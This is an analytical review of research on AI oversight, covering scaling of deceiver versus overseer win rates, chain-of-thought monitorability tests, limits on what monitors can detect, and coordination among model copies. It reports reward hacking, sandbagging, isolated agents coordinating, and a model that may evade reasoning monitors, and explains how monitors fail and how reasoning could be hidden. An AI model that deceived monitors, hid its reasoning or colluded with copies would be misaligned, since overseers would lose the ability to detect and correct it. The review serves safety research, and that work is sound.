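The Debate figure shouldn't reassure a developer, because it is only slightly better than guessing. A judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. This difference makes Debate look much safer than the rest.

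All the estimates extend the lines beyond the data. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general Elo, so no pair had a gap of 400. Even if the first overseer were the weakest model in the study, the final deceiver would have a general Elo of 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested. The researchers assume that performance in neither role levels off before that point. Because the slopes are unequal, the estimates also depend on the first overseer's general Elo. For example, if a single step has a 10% chance of success and the deceiver's slope exceeds the overseer's by 0.5, raising both models by 200 points lowers the chance to about 6%, even though the gap stays the same.

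A small error in a slope causes a larger error in predicted Elo the further the prediction is from the middle of the tested range. At 1503, that distance is about 260 points, so an error of 0.2 in the deceiver's slope shifts its predicted domain Elo by about 50 points. That would change a single-step estimate of 10% to about 8% or 13%, depending on the direction of the error. The differences between Wargames, the code-review game and Mafia are about this size, so their ranking is unreliable.

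*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect trends to steepen beyond the tested range, though it is about the effort needed to bring a model up to a safety target, not win rates. If that effort is the sum of several parts that grow at different constant rates, the fastest-growing part makes up a growing share of the total. A fit on small models then underestimates how fast the total will grow among large ones.

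The same arithmetic could apply to deceivers. Suppose a deceiver's odds of winning are the sum of two parts. One part starts at 0.5 and doubles with every 200 points of general Elo, and the other starts at 0.05 and doubles with every 100 points. The deceiver's slope then rises from about 0.66 to 0.97 after a gain of 800 points. This is a good reason to distrust a straight line far from the data, but it doesn't show which side gains, because overseers might also have several ways of winning, in which case their slope would rise too.

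Canale considers the study by Engels and colleagues one of the closest to the kind of law he has in mind, and notes that most such studies use only a few model sizes or mix models from different families. The four strongest of the 14 models come from Google and OpenAI, while three of the four weakest come from Meta. Some of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from how each company trains its models.

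The researchers also relied on prompts to make the models deceive. They would have preferred to train them to do so but couldn't train the proprietary ones. If prompting brings out less of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's, the deceiver's measured slope will be too shallow. For example, a shortfall of zero for the weakest model and 100 points for the strongest would reduce the slope by about 0.36. That could be enough to make overseers appear to have an advantage when the slopes are actually equal. The results favored overseers in three of the four games.

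Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability, but this is unlikely to change which slope is steeper, because the same 14 ratings are used for both roles. If the Arena scale compresses real differences in capability by half, both slopes double. Random errors in the ratings tend to flatten both lines in the same proportion. An imperfect measure can still make the size of the difference between the slopes, and any estimate at 400 points, quite wrong.

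The age of the experiments is another limitation. They ran between February and April 2025, and none of the 14 models was a reasoning model. Extended reasoning might help one role more than the other, and if so, these slopes would not apply to current pairs.

### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models. Later papers mostly cite the study for its general approach. Coffey and colleagues, for instance, cite it to help motivate their car-sale experiment.

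Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent grid in *FormalJudge*. They paired four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, in every combination of agent and judge. Each judge read 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs from each agent. Judges using ordinary prompts were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agent and 62% to 71% of the time about the largest. Small judges did worse than large ones.

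If these ranges cover all four judges, the 7-billion model judging itself scored at least 78%, and the 72-billion model judging itself scored at most 71%. Accuracy would then have fallen by at least seven points with no gap in either pair, as in the code-review game. But the ranges may instead reflect different ways of prompting, averaged over the judges, which would make this comparison invalid. Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable judge, was right only 71% of the time about the 7-billion agent when it had a plain prompt.

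Zhou and colleagues also tried a method in which the judge answers simple yes-or-no questions about a run and a logic program combines the answers. Accuracy was 91% to 96% for every size of agent and varied little between judges. Because there was almost no slope for either role, results barely depended on the gap or the level. Slopes evidently depend on the task and the overseer's tools as well as on the models, so a developer can't assume that slopes measured in one oversight system will hold in another.

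*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) seems more hopeful. It studied models trained on labels assigned with a lie detector's help, and undetected deception became rarer as the models grew. Canale reports that, with a detector that catches 99% of lies, it fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family. However, the comparison holds the detector's hit rate constant across models. In a paired test, the deceiver's slope measures how much a stronger deceiver lowers the hit rate, so this study can't show whether the slope is steep or shallow.

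The relative-gap claim also needs general capability to be a good guide to skill in each role. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tested ten models in a smaller version of Mafia. One player is the deceiver, a detective knows who the deceiver is, and a villager has to decide which of them to believe. If x is the deceiver's skill, y is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference, their formula is

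log-odds of the deceiver winning = v·(x − y).

They fitted the formula to 14,000 games in 140 combinations of models. To test it, they repeatedly fitted it to 112 combinations and predicted the other 28. The squared error was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. The difference between role skills predicted the results well, which supports one half of Engels and colleagues' approach.

The villager is the overseer here, and a more sensitive villager responds more strongly to whichever player is more skilful. This helps the deceiver when it is better than the detective. If x − y is 1, the deceiver wins 73% of the time when the villager's sensitivity is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. In the Elo formula, by contrast, a better overseer always lowers the deceiver's chances.

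Larger models had no consistent advantage in any role. As villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also did better than Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who chose an overseer for this game by general capability could have made a very poor choice.

Engels and colleagues found broad trends across four games, and one small game can't overturn them. But individual models can still fall far from a trend that holds on average. If each model's domain Elo is typically 75 points above or below its trend line, the difference between two models is typically off by about 106 points. An overseer in a pair that should be even could then have anywhere from about a 35% to a 65% chance of winning. So even in a game with equal slopes, a developer can't predict a particular pair's result from the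 gap alone, and should measure the chosen overseer's skill in its role directly.

Training can also change that skill without changing general capability much. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), researchers trained the monitor along with the agent. Once a weaker monitor had adapted, deception fell to about the same low level as with the original monitor. Such training raises the overseer's line in the Elo formula and so changes the constant c. If developers train newer overseers for the role but left older ones untrained, results at a constant gap will improve from one generation to the next even if the slopes are equal.

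On some tasks, general capability may hardly help the overseer. *The Oversight Gap* measured how far nine monitors fell short of the best possible accuracy on a task where a 20-line program could make the necessary check. The shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 percentage points, and their rank correlation with capability was 0.15. Nine monitors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But the same models scored almost perfectly once they knew what to compare, so most of the shortfall was not due to a lack of capability.

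## When the overseer lacks information rather than capability

Replacing an overseer with a more capable one won't help much if the first one failed because it couldn't see the evidence or didn't know what to look for. The capability gap between deceiver and overseer doesn't measure either problem. Two experimenters could test the same deceiver against the same overseer and get very different catch rates because one of them let the overseer read the deceiver's reasoning, gave it longer to think, or told it more about what to look for. For today's pair to stand in for a later one, both the capability gap and these conditions have to match.

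A mismatch can also distort comparisons between pairs. In the formula for METR's grid, c is a constant and m is the slope for the monitor's capability. If better conditions for the overseer only lowered c, every pair would shift by the same amount and comparisons between pairs would still hold. But if better conditions also raised m, they would change how much a stronger overseer helps. The catch rate could then rise with capability level under one set of conditions and fall under another.

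*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared overseers that lacked information with overseers that lacked skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for answers to two-option questions, and models of equal or lesser strength judged the arguments. In three of the nine tasks, the answer was in an article that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read. In the other tasks, the judge saw the same material as the debaters and was weaker only in knowledge or reasoning.

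Judges who couldn't see the article did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but no better than judges who had read the article. When the judges lacked only skill, a debate helped slightly or not at all. The same models did both kinds of task, so the size of the capability gap can't explain the difference. Engels and colleagues also withheld the source material from the judges in their Debate game, so their results may not apply to an overseer that can read everything the deceiver can.

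### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on what monitors can learn from an agent's reasoning. The study used 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 test environments in total.

In an intervention evaluation, the experimenter changes the agent's prompt, for example by adding a hint that a professor favours answer B. If the agent then picks B more often, the monitor should be able to find signs of the hint in the agent's reasoning. A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor uses the agent's reasoning or actions to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task.

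OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (its catch rate) by its true negative rate (the share of innocent runs it doesn't flag). A monitor with an 80% catch rate that leaves 95% of innocent runs unflagged scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike the catch rate, the score can't be raised simply by flagging more runs.

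But a monitor that catches 95% of guilty runs and passes 80% of innocent ones also scores 0.76, although it raises four times as many false alarms. Experimenters comparing pairs should therefore report the two rates separately, or hold the false positive rate constant as METR did.

Researchers also disagree about what the score measures. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same product, treats monitorability as a property of the agent, independent of the monitor's abilities. OpenAI treats it as a property of the agent and monitor together. This is more useful for paired tests because a weak monitor might miss something a strong one would find in the same text.

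### Problems with the evaluations

In the intervention evaluations, nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. Suppose an agent picks B 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the B answers given with it, but the experimenter doesn't know which ones. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor full marks for its catch rate if it flags at least half of all the B answers given with the hint.

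This method gives misleading results when the hint has no real effect. On about half of such questions, the agent will pick B slightly more often with the hint by chance alone, and a monitor that correctly flags nothing then seems to be missing cases. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this misled them. Monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging over the course of one of OpenAI's training runs. Under a stricter rule for keeping questions, fewer than 10% of the questions were still valid from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. An experimenter comparing model generations could easily have mistaken this false decline for an effect of capability level.

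The new rule uses 60% of the agent's answers to decide whether to keep a question and the rest to calculate the score, so the same lucky answers can't both qualify a question and inflate its score. Guan and colleagues collect 30 answers with the hint and 30 without it, so the decision depends on 18 of each. With that many answers, the rule is strict enough that a hint that really raised the share of B answers from 30% to 60% would pass only about half the time.

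Outside researchers ran hint tests on three DeepSeek models. On average, about 16% or 17% of 445 difficult science questions qualified for each model, and only 3% to 5% of 500 mathematics questions did. Different questions can qualify for different models, so two agents with scores on the same test may have answered largely different questions.

The same researchers found a weakness in one of the outcome-property evaluations. OpenAI made programming tasks "impossible" by taking a known solution and requiring one several times shorter or faster. The scoring counted any agent that passed every test as having cheated, but some agents' solutions were genuine. For one problem, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a valid solution with 93. When the researchers excluded genuine solutions and cases where the agent had a reasonable excuse, the monitor's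 score on the two length tests rose by about 17 percentage points.

This error probably grows with the agent's capability. A better programmer will find more genuine solutions within limits that were supposed to make the task impossible, and a monitor that correctly doesn't flag them will lose points. The monitors' scores would then fall from one generation to the next even if the agents were no better at deceiving and the monitors no worse at detecting deception.

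The critics also argue that only the outcome-property evaluations provide much evidence about catching misbehaviour. A model that mentions a hint or writes out its mathematical steps is communicating well, but this doesn't show how it would behave if it had something to hide. This is a fair objection to replacing a paired test with the whole suite, but the intervention and process evaluations are still useful for measuring how much of the agent's thinking the monitor can see.

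### Actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI compared monitors that could read either an agent's actions and final answer, its reasoning, or all of its messages. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. METR's monitors also did better when they could read GPT-5's reasoning. The benefit depends on the task, however, and reading the reasoning helped monitors little in one evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

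A much weaker overseer can sometimes catch a model's misbehavior if it can read the model's reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o monitored the company's most advanced reasoning model at the time during its training. GPT-4o was effective at spotting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did much worse. The model had not been instructed to deceive its monitor, however, and one that was trying to might have been harder to catch.

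According to Guan and colleagues, a monitor can fail even when it can read an agent's reasoning, either because the information it needs is missing or because the information is in a form it can't understand. Missing steps are not always a problem. If an agent doing long multiplication doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

The example also suggests that how much information an overseer needs depends on its capability. A strong agent may skip steps that are as obvious to it as 2 × 2 = 4, leaving text that a capable overseer can follow but a weak one cannot. If stronger agents skip harder steps, overseers will need to know more to follow them, and a test in which the agent writes out every step will overestimate how well later overseers can do.

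Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derived a limit on how much the reasoning can help. Let I be the information that the reasoning provides about whatever the monitor is looking for, beyond the information already in the prompt. The accuracy of the best possible monitor can then rise by no more than

√(2·I),

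where I is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If I is 0.02, the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points. Reasoning that reveals a lot about the output may still contribute nothing here. For example, an agent might explain at length how its program works without mentioning the one feature that the monitor needs to know about.

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The "information gap" comes from misreading what the agent's reasoning implies about its output. The name is slightly confusing, because the information is present but the monitor fails to extract it. "Elicitation error" is the error that would remain even if the monitor knew exactly what the agent had produced. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models and suggest reducing it with more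 capable monitors, longer thinking or better instructions.

A monitor that is a copy of the agent would have no information gap in this sense, because it could predict the agent's output perfectly. But a developer that fears scheming can't trust a copy, so it has to accept that the monitor will misread the agent to some extent. The amount of misreading may depend on how similarly the two models were trained as well as on the capability gap, since similar training may help the monitor interpret the agent's reasoning.

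### How long the two models think

A monitor can also learn more from the same transcript by thinking longer. OpenAI had many monitors watch GPT-5 Thinking and varied how much each reasoned before its verdict. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved with longer thinking. In a separate comparison with o4-mini as the agent, extra thinking improved the monitor faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it couldn't.

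The value of access to the agent's reasoning therefore depends on how long the monitor thinks. Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 20 Elo points without access and 50 points with it. After three doublings, the advantage of access has grown by 90 points. An experimenter who tests only monitors that answer immediately will underestimate the value of access for a developer that plans to let its monitors think.

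Extra thinking can also make up for a lack of capability. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested how well models judge the progress of agents that operate a computer. A smaller judge with more time to reason often did better than a larger judge with less time, and it cost less. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting, identified the goal of each step with 97.0% accuracy, close to the human figure of 98.4%. However, none of the agents was trying to deceive the judges, so we can infer little from this about how far extra thinking can compensate for a capability gap when the deceiver makes the evidence hard to find.

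More reasoning doesn't always help. In the same study, judges sometimes did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and longer reasoning made some of them overestimate how achievable a goal was. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped judges most when they had to check intermediate steps, as in mathematics and programming. It was mostly redundant when the right verdict was obvious, and sometimes hurt by making the judge consider irrelevant points. So an overseer's gains from longer reasoning on code may not carry over to other work.

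An experimenter who wants to keep the overseer's thinking time constant across generations must also decide whether to hold it constant per run or relative to transcript length. Suppose today's overseer uses 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) to think about a 20,000-token transcript, and a later deceiver does longer tasks that produce 80,000 tokens per run. If the later overseer still gets 2,000 tokens, it has a quarter as many for each part of the transcript. If its budget grows with the transcript, it needs 8,000 tokens per run. Neither choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to test each pair with at least two budgets and report how much the catch rate depends on them.

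OpenAI found that agents are also generally easier to monitor when they think for longer, presumably because they write down more of what they are doing. To separate this effect from that of model size, it trained a family of models whose initial training computing power varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that scored equally well on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

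Smaller models that reasoned for longer could match larger models that reasoned briefly, and they were easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a developer could make this swap on purpose. The drawback, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", is that the smaller model needs more computing power per answer and may be slightly less capable than the large model would be with the same extra computing power.

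This is strong evidence that a capability gap can't fully determine the result. Two agents with the same capability score can differ in how easily the same monitor can oversee them, because one does more of its thinking in text. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was well off the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The capability scores also came from the same fields as the training, and the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work.

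A developer can also get more reasoning out of an agent after it has finished. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. The monitor's results improved, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answers.

### A ceiling that capability can't raise

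If the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence, no amount of thinking will allow the overseer to reach the right verdict. In *The Oversight Gap*, a preprint from September 2026, Xin Xu expresses this as a limit on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent runs that the overseer leaves alone:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts of innocent runs and those of runs with a violation. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible transcripts, between the probability that an innocent run's transcript falls in the set and the probability that a violating run's transcript does. TV is 0 when both kinds of run produce each transcript with the same probability, and 1 when they never produce the same transcript.

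The transcripts that an overseer would flag form one such set. The probability that a violating run falls in this set is the catch rate, and the probability that an innocent run does is the false positive rate. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ · (catch rate − false positive rate), so it can't exceed ½ + ½ · TV.

Suppose 40% of deceptive runs leave a trace that never appears in innocent runs, while the other 60% look exactly like innocent ones. TV is then 0.4, and balanced accuracy can't exceed 70%. An overseer reaches this limit by flagging every run with the trace and no others, which catches 40% of deceptive runs and passes every innocent one. If the developer accepts a false positive rate of 5%, the overseer can also flag 5% of the runs without a trace, which raises its catch rate to 43%, the most that any overseer, however capable,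 can achieve at that rate with these transcripts.

The Elo formula has no such limit, since it predicts that an overseer with a high enough rating will win nearly every time. A curve fitted to weak overseers could therefore predict a catch rate of 90% when the evidence allows at most 43%. This limit can also change while the gap between the overseer and the deceiver stays the same. If only 20% of a later deceiver's runs left a trace, the best possible catch rate would fall to 24%.

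Letting the overseer read more, such as the agent's reasoning, can improve its best possible performance but never reduce it, because the overseer could always ignore the extra material. In practice, a weak overseer may fail to ignore this material and do worse.

### Nine monitors and a simple check

Xu built a test in which the distance (TV) was known exactly, to find out how close monitors come to the ceiling. The monitor watches a service that holds data for many customers. A user asks the assistant for an item of personal data, such as a delivery address. In runs with a violation, the reply contains another customer's data. If the leaked item is a plausible address, the monitor can't tell from the transcript that anything is wrong, and TV is 0. If the assistant gives a blood group as the delivery address, the error is obvious, and TV is 1. Mixing the two kinds of leak gives any distance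 in between.

At a distance of 0, all nine monitors scored about 50%, which is the best possible score. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the reply was a possible value for the requested item scored 100%. The monitors averaged only 60.9%, and the best one scored 70%.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind. Among the seven models that took both versions of the test, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The instruction made no difference at a distance of 0, as the limit requires.

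Xu concludes that most of the shortfall was not due to a lack of capability, but finding the right check without help is also a capability, and stronger models might be better at it. Xu's monitors also had at most 40 tokens for their verdict, which left almost no room to reason. With more room, some might have found the check on their own.

The monitors' capability showed no clear link to their shortfalls, but with nine models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so a lack of capability could still contribute. It may account for some of the 16.2 points of the shortfall that the instruction left unexplained.

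Other versions of the test separated missing evidence from missing instructions. In these, the distance for a single transcript was always 0. Some monitors also received a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed, and others received the correct value from the user's record. Xu tested each condition with and without a rule that told the monitor what to compare. The table gives the average balanced accuracy:

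| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

With only one transcript, the monitors that received the rule had to predict the value from the second run. Their predictions were correct 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most repeated the value already in the transcript. When Xu let the monitors answer that they couldn't verify the reply, which was the correct response, they gave that answer in only 12.6% of cases.

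These results come from a single-author preprint about data leaks, and none of its runs included a deceiving model. The models tested ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by the standards of late 2026. The limit is a mathematical fact and applies to any overseer, but it is unknown how far short of it a current monitor would fall against a model trying to deceive it.

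### What the overseer knows to look for

A developer could respond to these results by giving its overseer a precise instruction, but the overseer can then miss leaks that the instruction doesn't cover. In another of Xu's tests, the assistant's reply mentioned both the requested value and a second item of data, and either could leak. Monitors that compared only the requested value between two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and 1.4% of leaks in the second item, while flagging 0.9% of innocent runs. Monitors that were told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second item but also flagged 75.7% of innocent runs.

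An instruction that works well for one task may also fail on another. When Xu tested sycophancy instead of leaks, the comparison rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99% to 89%. GPT-4o mini did no better than chance on sycophancy with the rule, despite scoring in the high nineties on leaks.

A catch rate therefore makes sense only alongside the question the overseer had to answer. *OwlSight* (2026) gives an example from one of OpenAI's process evaluations. The monitor correctly answered yes when asked whether the agent had solved a science problem with the Pauli exclusion principle, and no when asked whether the same reasoning used the binomial theorem. A monitor given only the second question would not have reported that the agent used the Pauli exclusion principle.

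In a paired test, the experimenter knows the deceiver's side task and could easily write the overseer an instruction that happens to fit it. The developer of a future model won't have this knowledge. METR avoided the problem by asking its monitors about any aim other than the assigned task. A more detailed instruction can still be fair if its author hasn't seen the side tasks and has the same amount of time to improve it for each overseer.

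An experimenter can separate a lack of information from a lack of capability by running a weak and a strong overseer on the same transcripts, with and without the deceiver's reasoning. Suppose that, at the same false positive rate, the weak overseer catches 50% of deceptive runs without the reasoning and the strong one catches 54%. With the reasoning, they catch 75% and 85%. Using the stronger overseer then adds 4 points without the reasoning and 10 with it, while access to the reasoning adds 25 points for the weak overseer and 31 for the strong one. A developer with these results should secure access to the reasoning before moving to a stronger overseer.

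If even the strong overseer misses a run, the evidence may be missing, but the overseer's failure doesn't prove that. Asking a model whether the evidence is missing is no more reliable. For an earlier version of *The Oversight Gap*, two frontier models judged that a single transcript gave no clue in any of the 40 test cases. But in 25 of the 28 cases where the two customers' values could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could have beaten chance by flagging high values. Correcting this flaw overturned three of the study's findings, including that reasoning made oversight worse.

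## Abilities that appear only in stronger models

The strongest argument that the capability level matters is that a later deceiver may be able to do something that neither model in a current pair can do. Results from current pairs may not apply to that deceiver, whatever the capability gap between the paired models. Experimenters can decide whether the overseer reads the deceiver's reasoning, but they can't give today's deceiver an ability that no existing model has.

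The formula from the oversight games can express the argument. Suppose the slopes for the two roles are equal, so that the gap alone has decided every result so far. Models then gain a new ability when their general capability reaches a level T. It is worth J points of domain Elo to a deceiver and K points to an overseer. The deceiver's advantage becomes

D − O = c + n·Δ + J·[deceiver ≥ T] − K·[overseer ≥ T],

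where each bracket equals 1 if the model has reached T and 0 if it hasn't. In the table, T is 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, J is 200, and the overseer has an even chance of winning before the ability appears. K is 200 if the ability helps both roles equally and 0 if it helps only deceivers.

| Overseer (ECI) | Deceiver (ECI) | Overseer's chance if the ability helps both | Overseer's chance if it helps only deceivers |
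|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 165 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 175 | 24% | 24% |
| 170 | 185 | 50% | 24% |

All three pairs have the same 15-point gap. GPT-6 Astra, at 167, is the highest-rated model in Epoch's September results, so every pair an experimenter could build from those models is below T, and J does not appear in the data. The experimenter could imitate the second row by widening the gap until the overseer's chance fell to 24%, but would need to know J to choose the right gap.

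Three abilities could plausibly appear only in stronger models if they emerged suddenly rather than gradually: reasoning at length without writing anything down, controlling what their written reasoning reveals, and coordinating with many copies of themselves.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which usually produce text one token at a time. Each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Reasoning that has too many dependent steps for one pass has to continue through the text the model has written. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns this limit into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

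Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, text counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since altered the model to use the text as a code for something else. For a standard transformer with L layers, an internal width of d and a context of S tokens, their version of the measure is about

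L · (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width raises this by less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Two recent models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth per layer. The researchers find Kimi K3's somewhat concerning, but they attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in their definition of depth, which gives too much weight to long chains of very small calculations.

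A new architecture could abruptly speed up this slow growth in depth. A looped transformer passes through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so two loops double the depth of the 60-layer model to 10,320. Latent reasoning can add far more depth, because the model feeds its internal state back into itself without turning it into words, and every such step adds another full pass. After 1,000 steps, the same model would have a depth of about 5.2 million, roughly 300 times that of the deepest open model.

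Press reports suggest that Astra uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

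A model's depth limits how much it can reason without writing out steps, but a model may not reach that limit. For example, a model that knows who wrote a novel and where that writer was born may still fail to say where the novel's author was born if it can't write intermediate steps. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), language models persistently fail at such questions even when they know both facts. The researchers found that a looped architecture let models combine the facts reliably, which they attribute to the loops making different layers use the same internal format. A modest increase in depth could therefore bring a large increase in unwritten reasoning, which a developer who tracked only depth would not anticipate.

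### Control over the written reasoning

A model that still reasons in text might learn to control what the text reveals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures part of this ability. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A low score is reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't reshape its reasoning to mislead a monitor either.

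Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction, so it probably isn't specific to one task.

Following an instruction about letters is much easier than hiding a plan. A model gains little from leaving revealing words out of its text if it needs those words to solve the problem, and OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires. The danger therefore depends on whether a model can both control what it writes and do the harmful task without written reasoning. For example, if a deceiver can do 10% of harmful tasks without written reasoning and can control its text in 10% of attempts, both conditions hold in 1% of cases, assuming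 the two are independent. If each figure rises fourfold to 40%, both hold in 16% of cases, a sixteenfold increase.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and may be able to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, although the evidence comes largely from adversarial evaluations.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that the level of capability matters, because it can't separate level from gap. In the non-adversarial tests, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Improving the agent while keeping the same monitor widens the gap and also raises the pair's overall level. In the formula for METR's grid, c + n·x − m·y, only the agent's capability, x, changed. The comparison therefore gives evidence about n but not about m, so it can't test the relative-gap claim that the two are equal.

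A better comparison would have GPT-5.5 monitor GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol monitor Astra, provided the capability gaps in the two pairs turned out to be similar. If the monitor did worse in the newer pair, that would be evidence that the models' overall capability level affects monitoring.

The non-adversarial results are also mixed. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it generally scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out what the monitor needed. The difference shrank when Astra reasoned for longer. But when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, it scored higher on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hints in its prompts. The capability gap had widened by the same amount in both cases, so its effect must depend on what the monitor reads.

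### Coordination among copies

Every pair so far has had only one deceiver, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated on a large scale and reached milestones that they couldn't have reached alone. One-to-one pairs don't test this kind of coordination.

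The catch rate from a one-to-one test is a poor guide to how well an overseer would catch a group. Suppose an overseer flags 10% of deceptive runs in a one-to-one test, and 50 copies of the deceiving model each make one attempt. If the verdicts are independent, the overseer has a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one copy. If the copies behave so similarly that the overseer flags either all of them or none, the chance is only 10%. A group might also attempt things that no single copy could do, and a one-to-one test wouldn't include those attempts.

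Most experiments on coordination so far have been small games. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) covers more than 20 models in games where players must coordinate without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better by settling on whichever option stood out. They consistently failed when the obvious option depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge.

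*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of one model can coordinate by reasoning about each other. Each of 13 models played single-round games against itself, told only that the other player was the same model. The score is 0 if the copies do as well as players who choose independently at a standard equilibrium, 1 if they reach the best joint result and −1 if they reach the worst.

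For example, suppose two players receive 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The independent equilibrium gives them a combined 2.4 points on average, and the best result gives them 5. Two copies that always choose A earn 5 points and score 1. Two copies that choose at random average a combined 2.5 points and score (2.5 − 2.4) / (5 − 2.4), or about 0.04.

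The two frontier models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their scores showed no trend with size. Mistral 7B, for instance, generally did better than DeepSeek-R1 14B. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently, probably because two copies of a model that reason from the same information make the same choice.

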